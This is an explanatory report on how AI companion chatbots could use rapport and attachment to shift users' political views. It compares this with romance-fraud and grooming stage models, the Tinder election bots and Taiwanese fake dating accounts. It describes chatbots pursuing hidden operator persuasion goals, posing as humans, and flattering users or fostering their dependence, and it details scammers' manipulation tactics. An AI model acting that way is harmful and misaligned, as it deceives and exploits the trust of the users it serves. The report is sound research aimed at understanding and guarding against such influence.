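# How Conversational AI Could Use Intimacy and Rapport to Shift Political Views

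## What is an AI companion, and why compare it with romance fraud?

An AI companion is a chatbot built or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some chatbots, including Replika, Character.ai and the Chinese service XiaoIce, are sold for this purpose. People also confide in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which their makers designed mainly for work and information, and chatbots used this way are companions too. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines a companion as any AI system that provides companionship for a human, whatever its designer intended.

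People listen to their friends and partners. The political worry about companions is that if a chatbot becomes a friend, whoever controls it may gain some of a friend's influence over how the user sees a candidate or a policy. Romance fraud, in which someone uses a false romantic relationship to obtain money, is an obvious comparison because it is a well-documented case of people building a bond in order to exploit it.

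### Memory, persona and constant availability

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that continues whatever text it receives. On its own, the model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The chatbot seems like a single, continuous character largely because the surrounding software adds text to the model's input each time the user writes.

Part of that text is the persona, a description of the character with a name, a temperament and perhaps a life story. It is supplied by the operator, meaning the person or organisation that sets a chatbot's instructions and goals. The user often cannot see this description, but the model writes replies that fit it. The software also saves notes from earlier chats (a sister's name, a job interview on Thursday) and adds the relevant ones to the input later, so that on Friday the user gets a question about how the interview went. *Artificial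 Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) called Replika basic because it had no long-term memory, but memory is now an ordinary feature of general-purpose assistants.

An AI companion needs no special features to be available at any hour, and users value this highly. In *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a cross-country study of people who turn to AI for emotional support, participants rated round-the-clock access highest of all benefits, just ahead of low cost.

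In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) explain why these features might produce a bond using attachment theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people come to rely on particular others for comfort. They point to constant availability, replies that seem emotionally attuned, and the absence of any risk of rejection or betrayed confidence. Commercial design can also encourage a bond. Burtell and Woodside report that XiaoIce's developers explicitly optimised it for the number of exchanges per session. By the company's own count, it reached 23, compared with nine for text conversations between humans.

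People seem to drift into using general-purpose chatbots as companions, mostly without setting out to. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes emotional support as a common by-product of using chatbots for tasks. For example, someone who wants help with an awkward email to a manager mentions being upset about it and gets a sympathetic reply. Next time, they may open the app for the sympathy. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed 331 people who were still using chatbots at a second survey, and the number describing a companionship-oriented use rose from 173 to 217. The rise probably overstates what happens to a typical user, because the group excludes people who lost interest and quit.

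The models' replies may encourage the drift. Kaffee and colleagues sent 368 emotionally loaded test messages to four models, none of them a dedicated companion product. All four reinforced companionship much more often than they set boundaries, for instance by pointing the user towards other people. Newer models have since replaced these four, and the result may not apply to them.

### How many people use one

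Companion use is common among young people. In a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries by Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Most of these relationships do not sound all-consuming. In most countries, young people most often rated their AI companionship as middling, though almost half of the Australians with AI friends called the relationship high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. The researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

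Figures for adults are lower and depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that about half (49%) used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five had used one for emotional support. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites another national survey in which 16% of US adults had used AI for "social companionship", four times Pew's figure for companionship. Some people who talk to a chatbot about a divorce would presumably accept one of these labels but not another.

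The AI Security Institute, a British government body, polled 2,000 people. A third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, but only 5% had used bots designed as friends or romantic partners, according to GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support*. The pattern is similar in the United States, where 44% of adults use ChatGPT and 3% use Character.ai. A rule that covered only dedicated companion apps would therefore miss most of the people who confide in a chatbot.

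Company data give a much smaller figure. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships or personal reflection came up in 1.9% of messages. This is consistent with the surveys, which count people rather than messages. Someone who asks for recipes and spreadsheet formulas all week and confides once is counted in a survey as a person who confides in AI, but adds very little to the share of messages.

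Politics is also a minority use. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) puts the share of US adults who did so at 8%. That figure counts people who went looking for information, so it leaves out the conversations that matter here, in which a companion raises politics or a user mentions it while talking about their day.

### Rapport, attachment, persuasion and manipulation

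These four words are easy to confuse. Suppose a widower talks to a companion app every evening, and his town will soon vote on a new tram line.

He finds the app easy to talk to and feels that it understands him. This is rapport, the sense of being liked and understood by a conversation partner and at ease with them. It can appear within minutes and is not rare. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that 37% of those who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of that group sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do.

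After some months, the app goes down for a weekend, and the widower is miserable because he has come to depend on the evening talks. This lasting bond is called attachment, and researchers can measure it by how sad a person is when separated from the partner and how much they rely on the partner.

One evening the app lays out the case for the tram (shorter journeys, less traffic outside the school), and he warms to the idea. This is AI persuasion, which Burtell and Woodside define as a process in which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. They leave intent out of the definition because a system may shift beliefs that nobody set out to shift. Experimenters usually report the result as a persuasive effect, which is the difference in average opinion between people who had the persuasive conversation and a comparison group, often in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

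Now suppose that the tram's builder pays the app's operator to promote the line without the widower's knowledge, or that the app tells him it would feel abandoned if he voted no. Either would be manipulation, which is influence that works by hiding its purpose or exploiting a weakness. Philosophers dispute the exact boundary, but a workable test is whether he would object if he learned how the influence worked. The argument about traffic passes this test, but the threat of hurt feelings fails it even if the tram is a good idea.

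Finally, he might sign a pro-tram petition to please the app while privately thinking the line is a waste of money. This is compliance, meaning he does what the partner asks without changing his opinion.

So he can have any of these without the others. He may be deeply attached to the app and ignore everything it produces about trams, and a stranger with good arguments may persuade him in five minutes. Asking people whether anyone has manipulated them is also an unreliable way to measure manipulation. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a national poll in which 22% of American users of language models said they had felt manipulated. Some of them may only have been irritated by flattery, and people tend not to notice manipulation that works on them.

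### Three cases to keep apart

A chatbot could affect someone's politics through a relationship in at least three ways, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about another.

The case nearest to fraud is the disguised chatbot, which an operator passes off as a human, such as a woman from the next town who matched with the target on a dating app. The target is wrong about what is writing the messages and why. Software has replaced the scam worker, the often trafficked person who types the messages in an organised scam. Burtell and Woodside describe a milder precedent. In 2022 Cicero, a program that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, came first in an online tournament against 21 human players, who learned only afterwards that they had been dealing with an AI. This is some evidence that people can fail to notice an AI in the narrow setting of a board game, but it is weak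 evidence about months of intimate conversation.

The user of a companion with a hidden goal knows that the partner is artificial, but not that the operator has given it a political aim. Telling users that they are talking to an AI (identity disclosure) would tell them nothing new. They would need to know what the operator has instructed the chatbot to persuade them of (intent disclosure). Knowing that a companion is software also does not prevent a bond. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' own accounts, found that people gave these conversations emotional significance despite knowing that the partner was artificial.

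Burtell and Woodside gave an early statement of this worry in 2023. In their first example, a hungry user asks a virtual romantic partner what to eat, and it names a restaurant that has paid for the mention. In their second, a user watches a debate between two candidates and then messages the virtual partner, which asks what the user thought and steers the conversation to cast doubt on one candidate's competence. A celebrity endorsement or an attack ad has to use the same message for everyone, but the virtual partner can tailor the doubt to each user. It can do this in millions of conversations at once, without the volunteers and expense of door-to-door canvassing.

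The scenario is hypothetical and rests on three assumptions. The user must care enough about the companion to bring the debate to it, the chatbot must pursue the operator's aim without the user noticing, and the relationship must give the doubt more weight than it would carry coming from an unfamiliar chatbot with the same arguments. Burtell and Woodside had some evidence for the first assumption, from an interview study in which Replika users moved fairly quickly to sharing intimate details. They write only that this trust "may be leveraged", and the evidence supported little more than that.

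The remaining case is unintended reinforcement, where no one has a political goal. Chatbots tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them. When a user complains about immigration or landlords, the companion is likely to agree. Kaffee and colleagues list sycophancy among the behaviours that strengthen companionship, so the trait that makes a companion pleasant could also harden its user's opinions. Beliefs can shift without anyone planning it. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check its chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory language, and during their conversations he became convinced that it was sentient.

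Unintended reinforcement is also harder to detect than a hidden goal with the usual measure, the average change in users' views. Suppose one user moves from 70 to 80 on a 100-point scale, while another moves from 30 to 20. Both have become more extreme, but the average is still 50, so an experiment that compared only averages would show no effect. A companion with a hidden goal pushes everyone in the same direction, so any effect should show up in the average.

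### What fraud can and cannot tell us

Researchers have long studied romance fraud and grooming (building someone's trust and dependence to exploit them later). They have interviewed victims and divided the process into stages, each with its own aim, with the request coming late. Romance-baiting, also called "pig butchering", follows the same order but leads the victim into a fake investment. Research on companions is much newer, but it includes experiments, such as a four-week trial of AI that deliberately seeks a relationship with its user. Fraud research can suggest what to look for in a companion: which steps come before the request, what the target notices, and where an outsider could still step in.

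But the comparison needs testing, and there are good reasons to doubt parts of it. Fraud can be confirmed by checking whether money left an account, but a change of opinion leaves no such record, and the person may have had good reasons for it. Political persuasion can also be legitimate, as when a friend argues openly for a candidate, whereas selling a fake investment is always wrong. Fraud research also draws mostly on people who lost money, and seldom includes those who grew suspicious early and stopped replying. The stages therefore describe how successful scams unfold, and we can't use them to estimate how often a bond leads to the desired result.

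The comparison also fits some of the three cases better than others. It fits the disguised chatbot closely, except that the aim is a vote instead of a bank transfer. With an openly artificial companion, one of the fraudster's two lies is gone, and it is unclear whether the other is enough. In unintended reinforcement, nobody plans to make a request, so a model built around a planned request explains little, except perhaps how the trust forms.

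## How do romance scammers and groomers get from first contact to a request?

Much of the research on romance fraud relies on one stage model, which Whitty (2013) presented in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*. She derived it from interviews with 20 people, 19 of them living in Britain, who had each believed that a fictitious online partner was real. The interviews usually lasted three to five hours. Sixteen of the 20 had lost between £300 and £240,000. The other four had lost no money but still regarded themselves as victims, and their accounts offer some limited evidence of how the process can fail.

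### The seven stages

Stage 1 of the model describes the victim before a criminal makes contact. Everyone Whitty interviewed had gone onto a dating site hoping to find the ideal partner. One woman wanted a romance like those in Mills and Boon novels, in which someone would sweep her off her feet.

They then came across a profile that seemed to offer such a partner (stage 2). The partner only had to seem right to that particular reader, who often guessed at what a thin profile left out. The fake men were commonly widowers with a child and a good job, or officers in uniform, while the fake women were young, pretty and poor. The age gap was often large, which victims rarely found odd.

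In Whitty's account, grooming (stage 3) determines who will pay. The scammer offers what feels like a safe place to talk, and victims described sharing secrets they had never told anyone, including earlier partners. The scammer also claims to live or work abroad, which explains why the couple can't meet and leaves weeks or months for writing. Genuine online daters usually try to meet within a few weeks to see whether the person matches the profile. With a scammer, messages become part of the victim's daily routine, with one chat in the morning and another in the evening. One victim, Judy, described living for the morning email and worrying whenever there was a gap.

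Whitty explains the strength of these bonds with communication researcher Joseph Walther's hyperpersonal theory. It holds that people who know each other only through text can become more intimate than they would face to face. The writer has time to choose what to show, and the reader, who sees only this selection, idealises the writer. Victims could also keep the emails and reread them, so one declaration of love could affect them many times.

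Towards the end of the grooming, the scammer may ask for a small gift to see how the victim responds. The serious request comes in stage 4, which Whitty calls the sting. The scammer either asks for a modest sum and later asks for more, or presents a sudden crisis. Fiona's scammer groomed her for about a month, talking of marriage and a shared life in France and asking how much money she had. Then he sent an urgent plea for help by instant message. He had never asked her for anything before, and she handed over more than £90,000 over a weekend.

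If the victim refuses, the scammer goes back to grooming and tries again later. Some victims leave for good at this point. Mark began asking questions when the story became a little too much, and he left after the scammer turned aggressive and accused him of not caring.

Victims who pay enter stage 5, a series of new crises or small requests that can last for years. It ends when the victim runs out of money or learns the truth, usually from the police. In a few cases, once the victim had no money left, the scammer pressed them to perform sexual acts on webcam (stage 6).

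Whitty adds re-victimisation as stage 7 because the fraud sometimes continued after victims learned the truth. Some victims heard from someone posing as a police officer in West Africa, who claimed to have caught the criminal and offered to return their money for a fee. Other scammers admitted the fraud but claimed they had fallen in love with the victim during it. One man had been a victim of romance fraud more than 40 times.

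### Why victims pay, and why they keep paying

Agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one later. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique, and the usual explanation is that people like to be consistent. In a romance, the first payment may also feel like a commitment to the relationship. Starting with a large request can work too, because the smaller one that follows then seems moderate. This is called the door-in-the-face technique. Fred's supposed girlfriend asked him for about £2,000 for an airfare, and when he could not afford it, she accepted half.

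Most of the stories also included characters with official-sounding jobs, such as diplomats, lawyers and doctors. A "diplomat" told Elaine that the date stamp on a parcel from her partner had expired, and she paid £3,000 to renew it. These characters give the story authority, but victims can also come to see them as friends. Jane talked so often to Jim, the diplomat in her story, that she felt close to him, which was one reason she kept helping her supposed partner. She told Whitty that she still missed Jim's friendship.

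The requests appealed to ordinary decency. Scammers asked for money for a sick child, a hospital bill or university fees, and in most cases the victim expected to get it back because the scammer said he was only temporarily cut off from his funds. Refusing would seem like abandoning a person in trouble. Sometimes the scammer also threatened to leave. Pam's partner broke up with her and then made up with her, and she sent the money.

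Whitty suggests that victims keep paying for much the same reason that gamblers play again after a near miss on a slot machine, such as three lemons and an orange. The prize is usually a meeting with the partner. Victims paid for the plane ticket and planned the meeting, then were told that the partner had had an accident on the way to the airport. Pam dressed up, spent £50 getting to the airport and waited for a man who was due to take her to a cocktail party. Near wins make the goal feel close, and the money already spent makes it painful to give up.

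Many of the victims Whitty interviewed worked hard to check the scammer's story. They asked for boarding passes and official letters, and received forgeries. One woman wondered why an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam with a Nigerian airline, and the scammer changed the story to include a Nigerian ambassador. This fits badly with the popular explanation that strong emotion stops victims from thinking, so they miss the clues. Whitty thinks cognitive dissonance is a better explanation. People feel discomfort when a new fact clashes with something they believe, and they may relieve it by explaining the fact away. Most of the victims had also dismissed a warning from a friend or relative.

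The interviews cannot show how much each of these mechanisms matters. Whitty took most of them from earlier research on persuasion and fraud, then looked for them in what victims remembered. Fiona's case shows that a scammer can skip small requests, and only a couple of cases involved gifts meant to create a sense of obligation.

### An earlier version with five stages

*Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* (Whitty, 2015) describes the same crime in five stages: the profile, grooming, the sting, sexual abuse and revelation. This is the earlier version of the model, although it has the later publication date. It is based on the same 20 interviews, plus 200 posts by 100 people on a support website and an interview with a police specialist who had investigated these cases for four years.

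This version starts with the criminal's profile instead of the victim's hopes, and it ends when the victim finds out. A return to the scam appears only as an occasional "second wave". Whitty gives the continuation of the scam no stage of its own, but distinguishes four routes through the sting. The most common starts with small sums and builds up to a crisis. Some scammers go straight to a crisis, and some ask for a large sum and lower it when the victim resists (for one woman, from $2,000 to $300). Others keep asking for small amounts, often for a couple of years, without ever inventing a crisis. Lowering the request looked to Whitty more like a fallback than a plan, which suggests that scammers don't carefully plan everything.

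The five-stage version is also more specific about time. Scammers declared their love within a week or two and asked to move the conversation off the dating site, where the company might notice them. The grooming that followed lasted from a couple of weeks to more than a year. Victims often described this period as therapeutic. When Whitty asked whether the scammer had confided in them too, many realised that they had revealed much more than the scammer had.

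### Romance-baiting makes the request look like a favour

Researchers usually divide romance-baiting into three phases: contact, trust-building and extraction. The criminals call these hunting, raising and killing. For *Fake it till you make it*, Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer (2026) collected 42 leaked manuals for training scammers from public Telegram channels and analysed 26, stopping when further manuals added nothing new. The manuals ranged from a few pages to more than 200. They refer to scam workers as salespeople and to victims as customers.

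Scammers use small talk at first contact to screen targets. Nearly all the manuals that cover the whole process tell the scam worker to find out the target's age, occupation, marital status, home ownership and vehicles. Scammers may also bring up investing early to test the target's interest.

Building trust takes the longest. The scam worker pays steady attention to the target's daily life, reveals invented troubles a little at a time and talks about a future together. If the target does not respond to romance, some manuals recommend turning to family life and showing care for the target's children, which suggests that the method depends on a bond but not necessarily a romantic one.

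Scammers begin taking money with a small investment on a fake trading platform. The victim sees a profit and can even withdraw it, which builds confidence. The victim then makes larger deposits and never gets them back.

The victims Whitty interviewed mostly paid to rescue someone, whereas the target of romance-baiting believes the partner is doing them a favour. The manuals present the investment as a lucky chance and a route to a more successful life, and they instruct scam workers to stress that the decision is the victim's. Asyalı and colleagues link this to self-determination theory, which holds that people are motivated by feeling free, capable and connected to others. A victim who has chosen to invest, and has apparently done well at it, has less reason to feel pressured.

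Their unified stage model assigns seven such theories to the three phases and marks each as fully or partly present. Theories about self-presentation and gradual disclosure fit the contact phase best. Theories of attachment, love and mutual dependence fit trust-building, and theories of motivation fit extraction. In the model, attachment becomes less central during extraction because the bond has already made the victim willing to listen, while ambition and a sense of partnership have more influence.

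That claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Asyalı and colleagues narrowed 38 candidate theories to seven through discussion, so other researchers might have chosen a different set. One manual does name Maslow's hierarchy of needs, a well-known theory of motivation, so the match is not entirely the researchers' interpretation. But the manuals only show what somebody thought worth teaching, not whether scam workers follow the advice or whether it works. The researchers also relied largely on translation software, could not date the manuals and did not test the model on real chats. Most of the manuals were written to target Chinese victims.

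### How the conversation turns from love to money

Scammers' messages show how they can bring up money without alarming anyone. *The Language of Romance Crimes* (Carter, 2024) examines 71 extracts from 30 cases, following them through romance, a transition, finance and, in some cases, sextortion (threats to publish intimate images). Roger and "Camilla" exchanged more than 88,000 messages in eleven months, which left plenty of time for the conversation to change gradually.

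Carter's main finding is that scammers lay the groundwork for the request long before they mention payment. In what she calls the "set-up", the scammer introduces some harmless piece of information early and relies on it later. For example, James told a woman that he was new to internet dating and thought it better to get to know each other by email before meeting. This is normal on a dating site, but it also gave him an excuse if she later asked to meet. Peter said he wanted a partner who would walk through fire for him, as he would for her. This describes a relationship in which refusing to help would be a failure, without looking like a request for money.

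Dan used the idea of sacrifice in a similar way. He told Peggy that wealth meant nothing without someone to share it with, and that he would give up everything money could buy for what it could not. Twenty-seven days later, he asked her for money. When she refused, he accused her of valuing material things more than love and threatened her.

Scammers introduce secrecy just as indirectly. Dan mentioned that he had not told his mother or sister about a work contract, because they would make demands on him. Without asking Peggy to hide anything, he made it seem normal to keep financial matters from one's family and let her feel that he trusted her more than his own relatives. If she later kept such matters from her own family, nobody outside the relationship would be able to warn her.

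A scammer also has to refuse requests, especially for a meeting or a video call, and refusing invites suspicion. In several of Carter's extracts, the scammer turns a question about identity into one about loyalty. When one woman asked for a video call, the man said a rule required his captain's permission, then complained that she did not trust him. His complaint made her defend herself and moved the conversation away from who he was.

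Camilla handled the problem by claiming to be in distress. She told Roger that she was about to board an army plane to meet him for the first time, then spent the day writing about delays, hunger and exhaustion. Roger held back his frustration because she seemed to be suffering more than he was, and he ended up comforting her. Carter calls this "trauma bombing". It is also the kind of near win that Whitty describes, recorded as it happened.

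By the time the request comes, it may not look much like one. Adam told Carly that a lender had turned him down and that he had already raised $9,000 himself, and only then asked her for a loan, which he said he would repay with interest. He seemed to have tried other options and to be sharing the cost, and the deadline seemed to come from someone else. According to Carter, scammers can disguise a request so well that victims offer the money and believe it was their own idea. Advice to watch for strangers who suddenly demand cash is of little use here, because the victim doesn't see the scammer as a stranger or the request as a demand.

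However, Carter reads each message knowing that a criminal wrote it, and the study has no genuine conversations for comparison. Plenty of sincere people on dating sites also mention an old heartbreak, value honesty and want a partner who will stand by them. Carter argues that the tactics work because they resemble ordinary courtship. That resemblance makes a set-up much easier to recognise afterwards than at the time.

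The groundwork also fails sometimes. Stuart wrote to Viv about compromise, support in bad times and favours returned in the millions. She would not talk about love until they had met, and he disappeared without asking for anything.

### Child grooming, and the models side by side

The word "grooming" comes from research on child sexual abuse, and Whitty chose it because she saw a similar process in romance fraud. The psychologists Georgia Winters and Elizabeth Jeglic developed a five-stage model of sexual grooming that experts in the field have since helped to validate. The offender selects a victim, gains access to the child and isolates them, and develops trust. In the fourth stage, desensitisation, the offender gradually makes sexual talk and physical contact seem normal. In the fifth, maintenance, the offender keeps the child silent and within reach after the abuse.

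The table aligns the models by what the offender is trying to achieve. Asyalı and colleagues' unified model uses the same three phases as the general account of romance-baiting, so the two share a column.

| Aim | Whitty, seven stages | Whitty, five stages | Romance-baiting and Asyalı and colleagues | Carter, four stages | Winters and Jeglic, sexual grooming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find someone receptive | 1. Victim hopes for an ideal partner | No separate stage | Contact | No separate stage | Selection |
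| Gain access and attention | 2. Ideal profile | 1. Profile | Contact | Romance | Access and isolation |
| Build trust and dependence | 3. Grooming | 2. Grooming | Trust-building | Romance | Trust |
| Make the request seem normal | Late in 3: a small gift | Late in 2: a small gift | Late in trust-building: investment talk, small favours | Begins in romance, continues in transition | Desensitisation |
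| Get what the offender wants | 4. Sting | 3. Sting, by four routes | Extraction | Finance | The abuse itself, which is not a stage |
| Keep it going | 5. Continuation; 6. Sexual abuse | 3. Sting; 4. Sexual abuse | Extraction: larger deposits | Finance, then sextortion | Maintenance |
| After the victim finds out | 7. Re-victimisation | 5. Revelation, sometimes a second wave | No separate stage | No separate stage | No separate stage |

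The models match most closely in the middle rows, where trust comes before the main demand in every model. Desensitisation and Carter's transition are also similar, since both work by making each step seem only slightly different from the one before.

Grooming and romance scams are less alike in how they use isolation. Winters and Jeglic treat isolation as a separate aim of grooming, partly because a child usually has parents and teachers around. An adult on a dating site has no such guardians, so a scammer can isolate them more easily, by moving the conversation to a private app and making secrecy feel natural. The moral and legal difference is larger. A child cannot consent to what the offender wants, but an adult may lawfully give money to a partner, and a romance scam is fraud because the scammer deceives the victim.

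### How well do the stage models hold up?

The claim that grooming determines who pays is hard to test. Whitty writes that victims who had been groomed successfully complied with the request and that the others tried to leave. But the main sign of successful grooming in the interviews is that the victim paid, so the explanation is close to being true by definition. A better test would measure the bond before the request and check whether it predicted payment, which interviews held afterwards cannot do.

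One of the four people who lost no money offers a rough comparison. He left one scammer after two weeks, when the scammer asked for money and told a story about a business trip to Nigeria. It emerged in the interview that a second scammer, supposedly a woman in Romania, was deceiving him at the same time. She had waited more than a year before asking for money, and he still believed in her. Whitty takes this as a sign that more skilful grooming works better. But the mention of Nigeria, which many people associate with email fraud, could explain the difference just as well as the extra year.

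Stage 1 has a similar problem. All 20 interviewees wanted to find an ideal partner, but most people who join a dating site presumably do too. Without a comparison group of daters who met a scammer and lost interest, we can't tell whether this hope made anyone more vulnerable.

Another weakness is that the evidence relies on memory. Victims told their stories after learning how they ended, sometimes years later, and hindsight can make disorganized events look planned. Whitty's two accounts of the same interviews also conflict. The seven-stage account reports that scammers used webcam recordings to blackmail some victims, while the five-stage account reports that no participant mentioned blackmail. The accounts may differ because some people were interviewed twice.

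The research is also narrow. *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?* (Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 26 studies published up to 2021 and found that Whitty's model was the dominant framework. Whitty was an author of nine of them. All the studies of victims used data from the Global North, except those in Malaysia, and many of the samples were small and similar. Only two studies engaged directly and in depth with offenders, both in Ghana. The review covered only work in English, which probably explains some of the geographic imbalance.

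Lazarus and colleagues also object that the model neglects earlier work on Nigerian advance-fee fraud, much of it by West African scholars. In that fraud, the victim pays a small sum in the hope of receiving a much larger one, and new obstacles keep requiring new payments. This clearly resembles Whitty's later stages, which suggests that some of what keeps romance fraud victims paying may have little to do with romance, because escalating fees and near wins also work on people who are only after money.

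Newer evidence from manuals and saved messages partly addresses this problem, because it doesn't depend on victims' memories and it shows the offender's side. Like the interviews, it indicates that scammers usually build a relationship before making their main demand. Agreement among three different kinds of source makes this finding more credible, though none of them gives a success rate.

These sources give much less support to the idea that the stages follow a fixed order. Even in Whitty's model, a refusal sends the scammer back from the sting to grooming, and most people who reach the last stage have skipped the one before it. Carter found that scammers prepare for the request in the first days of courtship and continue the courtship while asking for money. In the romance-baiting manuals, scammers bring up investing in early conversations, when trust has barely begun to form. A single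 friendly message can therefore build trust, reveal what the target owns and prepare for a later request. The stages describe the offender's aims more reliably than they describe the order or timing of events. Grooming lasts anywhere from two weeks to more than a year, so the length of a relationship gives little indication of whether a request is near.

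## What changes when the aim is a political view instead of money?

A romance scammer wants a bank transfer, while someone using the same methods in politics might want a vote, a decision to stay home on election day, a shared post, or a slightly lower opinion of one candidate. Some of these are probably harder to get than money, and for most of them the operator could not tell whether the method had worked.

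### Why a vote is not like a payment

A payment takes a moment, whereas opinions tend to shift gradually and can shift back. Fiona's scammer needed her to be frightened only for a weekend, because what she thought after sending the £90,000 made no difference to him. An AI companion that lowered a user's opinion of a candidate in March would have achieved nothing if the opinion recovered before a vote in November.

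Scammers see the money arrive, so they soon learn which stories work. Political operators don't get this feedback because ballots are secret, and a user who promises an AI companion to vote one way can vote differently. An operator could count signed petitions or shared posts, but a user can comply with these requests without changing their views.

Fraud victims often discover the fraud eventually, but a user whose AI companion has talked them out of voting may never learn that an operator wanted this. They may also be content with their new opinion and feel no harm. A researcher trying to repeat Whitty's interviews would struggle to find participants, and could infer little about how common such influence is from a lack of complaints.

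The money from one scam victim can cover months of a scam worker's wages, but a single vote is worth almost nothing to a political operator. Political influence is only worthwhile if it reaches many people, so its viability depends heavily on the cost per persuaded person.

It is less clear whether a political request is easier or harder to make. Voters hear about candidates from adverts, relatives and the news, while a scam victim hears about the sick child or the stranded captain only from the scammer. Those other sources should weaken a companion's influence. But changing a vote costs the user no money. The people who asked scammers for boarding passes and official letters had thousands of pounds at stake, and few users would check a companion's opinion of a mayor as carefully.

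### The Tinder bots of 2017 and 2019

In the two days before the British general election of June 2017, a chatbot on the dating app Tinder asked thousands of people aged 18 to 25 how they planned to vote. The activists behind it, Yara Rodrigues Fowler and Charlotte Goodman, wanted to help remove the Conservative government. They had the idea after Rodrigues Fowler messaged all her Tinder matches to remind them to register to vote, and two software engineers built the bot for them.

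Volunteers lent their Tinder profiles to the bot for two hours at a time. The founders explained how it worked in a *New York Times* article, which Democracy Chronicles' *How the Tinder App Could Take Back the White House* (2017) quotes at length. The bot made each volunteer appear to be in a constituency where the vote was close, and approved every user there. When someone approved the volunteer's photograph in return, the bot asked how they planned to vote. It sent Labour voters a link to their nearest polling station, and did the same for supporters of another party if that party had the best local chance of beating the Conservatives. It asked supporters of other progressive parties to consider voting tactically. It sent undecided and right-leaning users either a list of Labour policies or a criticism of Conservative ones. Volunteers could join the chat at any time, so a match might talk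 to a program and then a person under the same photograph.

Global Dating Insights puts the number of lent profiles at 150. In i-D's *there was a tinder election bot fanning the fire*, the team roughly estimated that the bot had sent 30,000 to 40,000 messages, or at least 200 per profile. The number of people it reached was lower than the number of messages, because one conversation could take several.

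The founders told i-D that they could not yet measure the impact, but they pointed to Dudley North, where the bot had sent hundreds of messages and Labour won by 22 votes. Twelve people switching from the Conservatives to Labour could have decided the seat, but a leaflet or a neighbour might have persuaded that many. The team had picked seats where the vote was likely to be close, so a very close result in one of them is not surprising. Labour already held Dudley North, so at most the bot helped the party keep it.

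To show an effect, the team would have needed a comparison group. For example, the bot could have sent political messages to a random half of its matches, and the team could have asked all the matches afterwards whether and how they had voted. The founders heard about undecided voters who had received messages and were ready to change their minds, but were less likely to hear about people who ignored the bot or resented it.

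The day before the December 2019 election, a campaign called FCKBORIS, after the Conservative prime minister Boris Johnson, launched a successor. Volunteers aged 18 to 35 handed over access to their accounts, and this time they could not log in while the bot was running. Journalist Joe Goodman's *A bot on Tinder is chatting people up to help Labour* (2019) reported more than 500 sign-ups and over 10,000 messages by election day. Sifted's *Labour activists using Tinder election bots to sway vote* (2019) gave a lower figure of over 5,000 messages that afternoon, and later added that the total had reached about 20,000 by the end of the campaign.

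Two Sifted reporters tried the bot and were not impressed. Some replies were positive, but one match answered with a sexual proposition and another praised the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. Some matches asked why they should vote Labour, but the bot could not continue the conversation. On election day, it told people that the election was the next day. The Conservatives won comfortably, but an election result alone doesn't show whether a bot had an effect, which is also true of the 2017 bot and the result in Dudley North.

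We can't learn much about intimacy from either bot. Both relied on the attention that people give to a possible date, then raised politics almost immediately. They skipped the grooming stage that the fraud models place between the profile and the request. A language model could now answer the questions that the 2019 bot ignored and keep talking for months, so even a careful measurement of these bots would have been a poor guide to what an AI companion could do.

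### Fake dating accounts in Taiwan

The closest case to romance-baiting for votes comes from Taiwan. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation, found 294 coordinated accounts on Meta's platform Threads that posed as attractive women hoping to marry Taiwanese men. *Chinese Network Launches Hundreds of Fake Dating Accounts* (Lin, 2026) describes what exposed them. Seventy posted identical dating profiles, and one woman supposedly in Taiwan called Hsinchu rice noodles "sour and sweet" when the dish is savoury. An analysis of 457 posts found that the accounts posted mostly during Beijing office hours, with a break for lunch.

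The accounts appeared in May 2026, six months before local elections, and by late June they had posted nothing political. NewsGuard still suspected a political purpose, partly because 118 of them followed the naming pattern of a network that had attacked Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) in February. NewsGuard could not definitively link the accounts to the Chinese government, and they might also have been ordinary romance fraud. Lin mentions a Chinese-operated scam with no political content that used AI-enhanced dating profiles to target older American men. A seller of ready-made accounts could also supply both scammers and propagandists.

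Firmer evidence comes from 2025, when Taiwan held recall votes on lawmakers friendly to China. The Taiwanese think tank Doublethink Lab found 51 China-linked accounts that posed as Taiwanese women on dating sites and together posted the same slogan against the DPP's camp 91 times. These accounts used romantic profiles to spread a political message, but repeating a slogan is very different from courting a voter.

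Taiwanese officials described a slower method just before the November 2026 vote, when they reported nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta. In AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), a Reuters report, an official explains that such accounts often begin as ordinary Taiwanese users who post about everyday interests like fortune-telling. They later start to criticise the government and finally announce that they are too disappointed to vote. Much as in the fraud models, the accounts build trust before they turn to politics, but their aim is to discourage voters.

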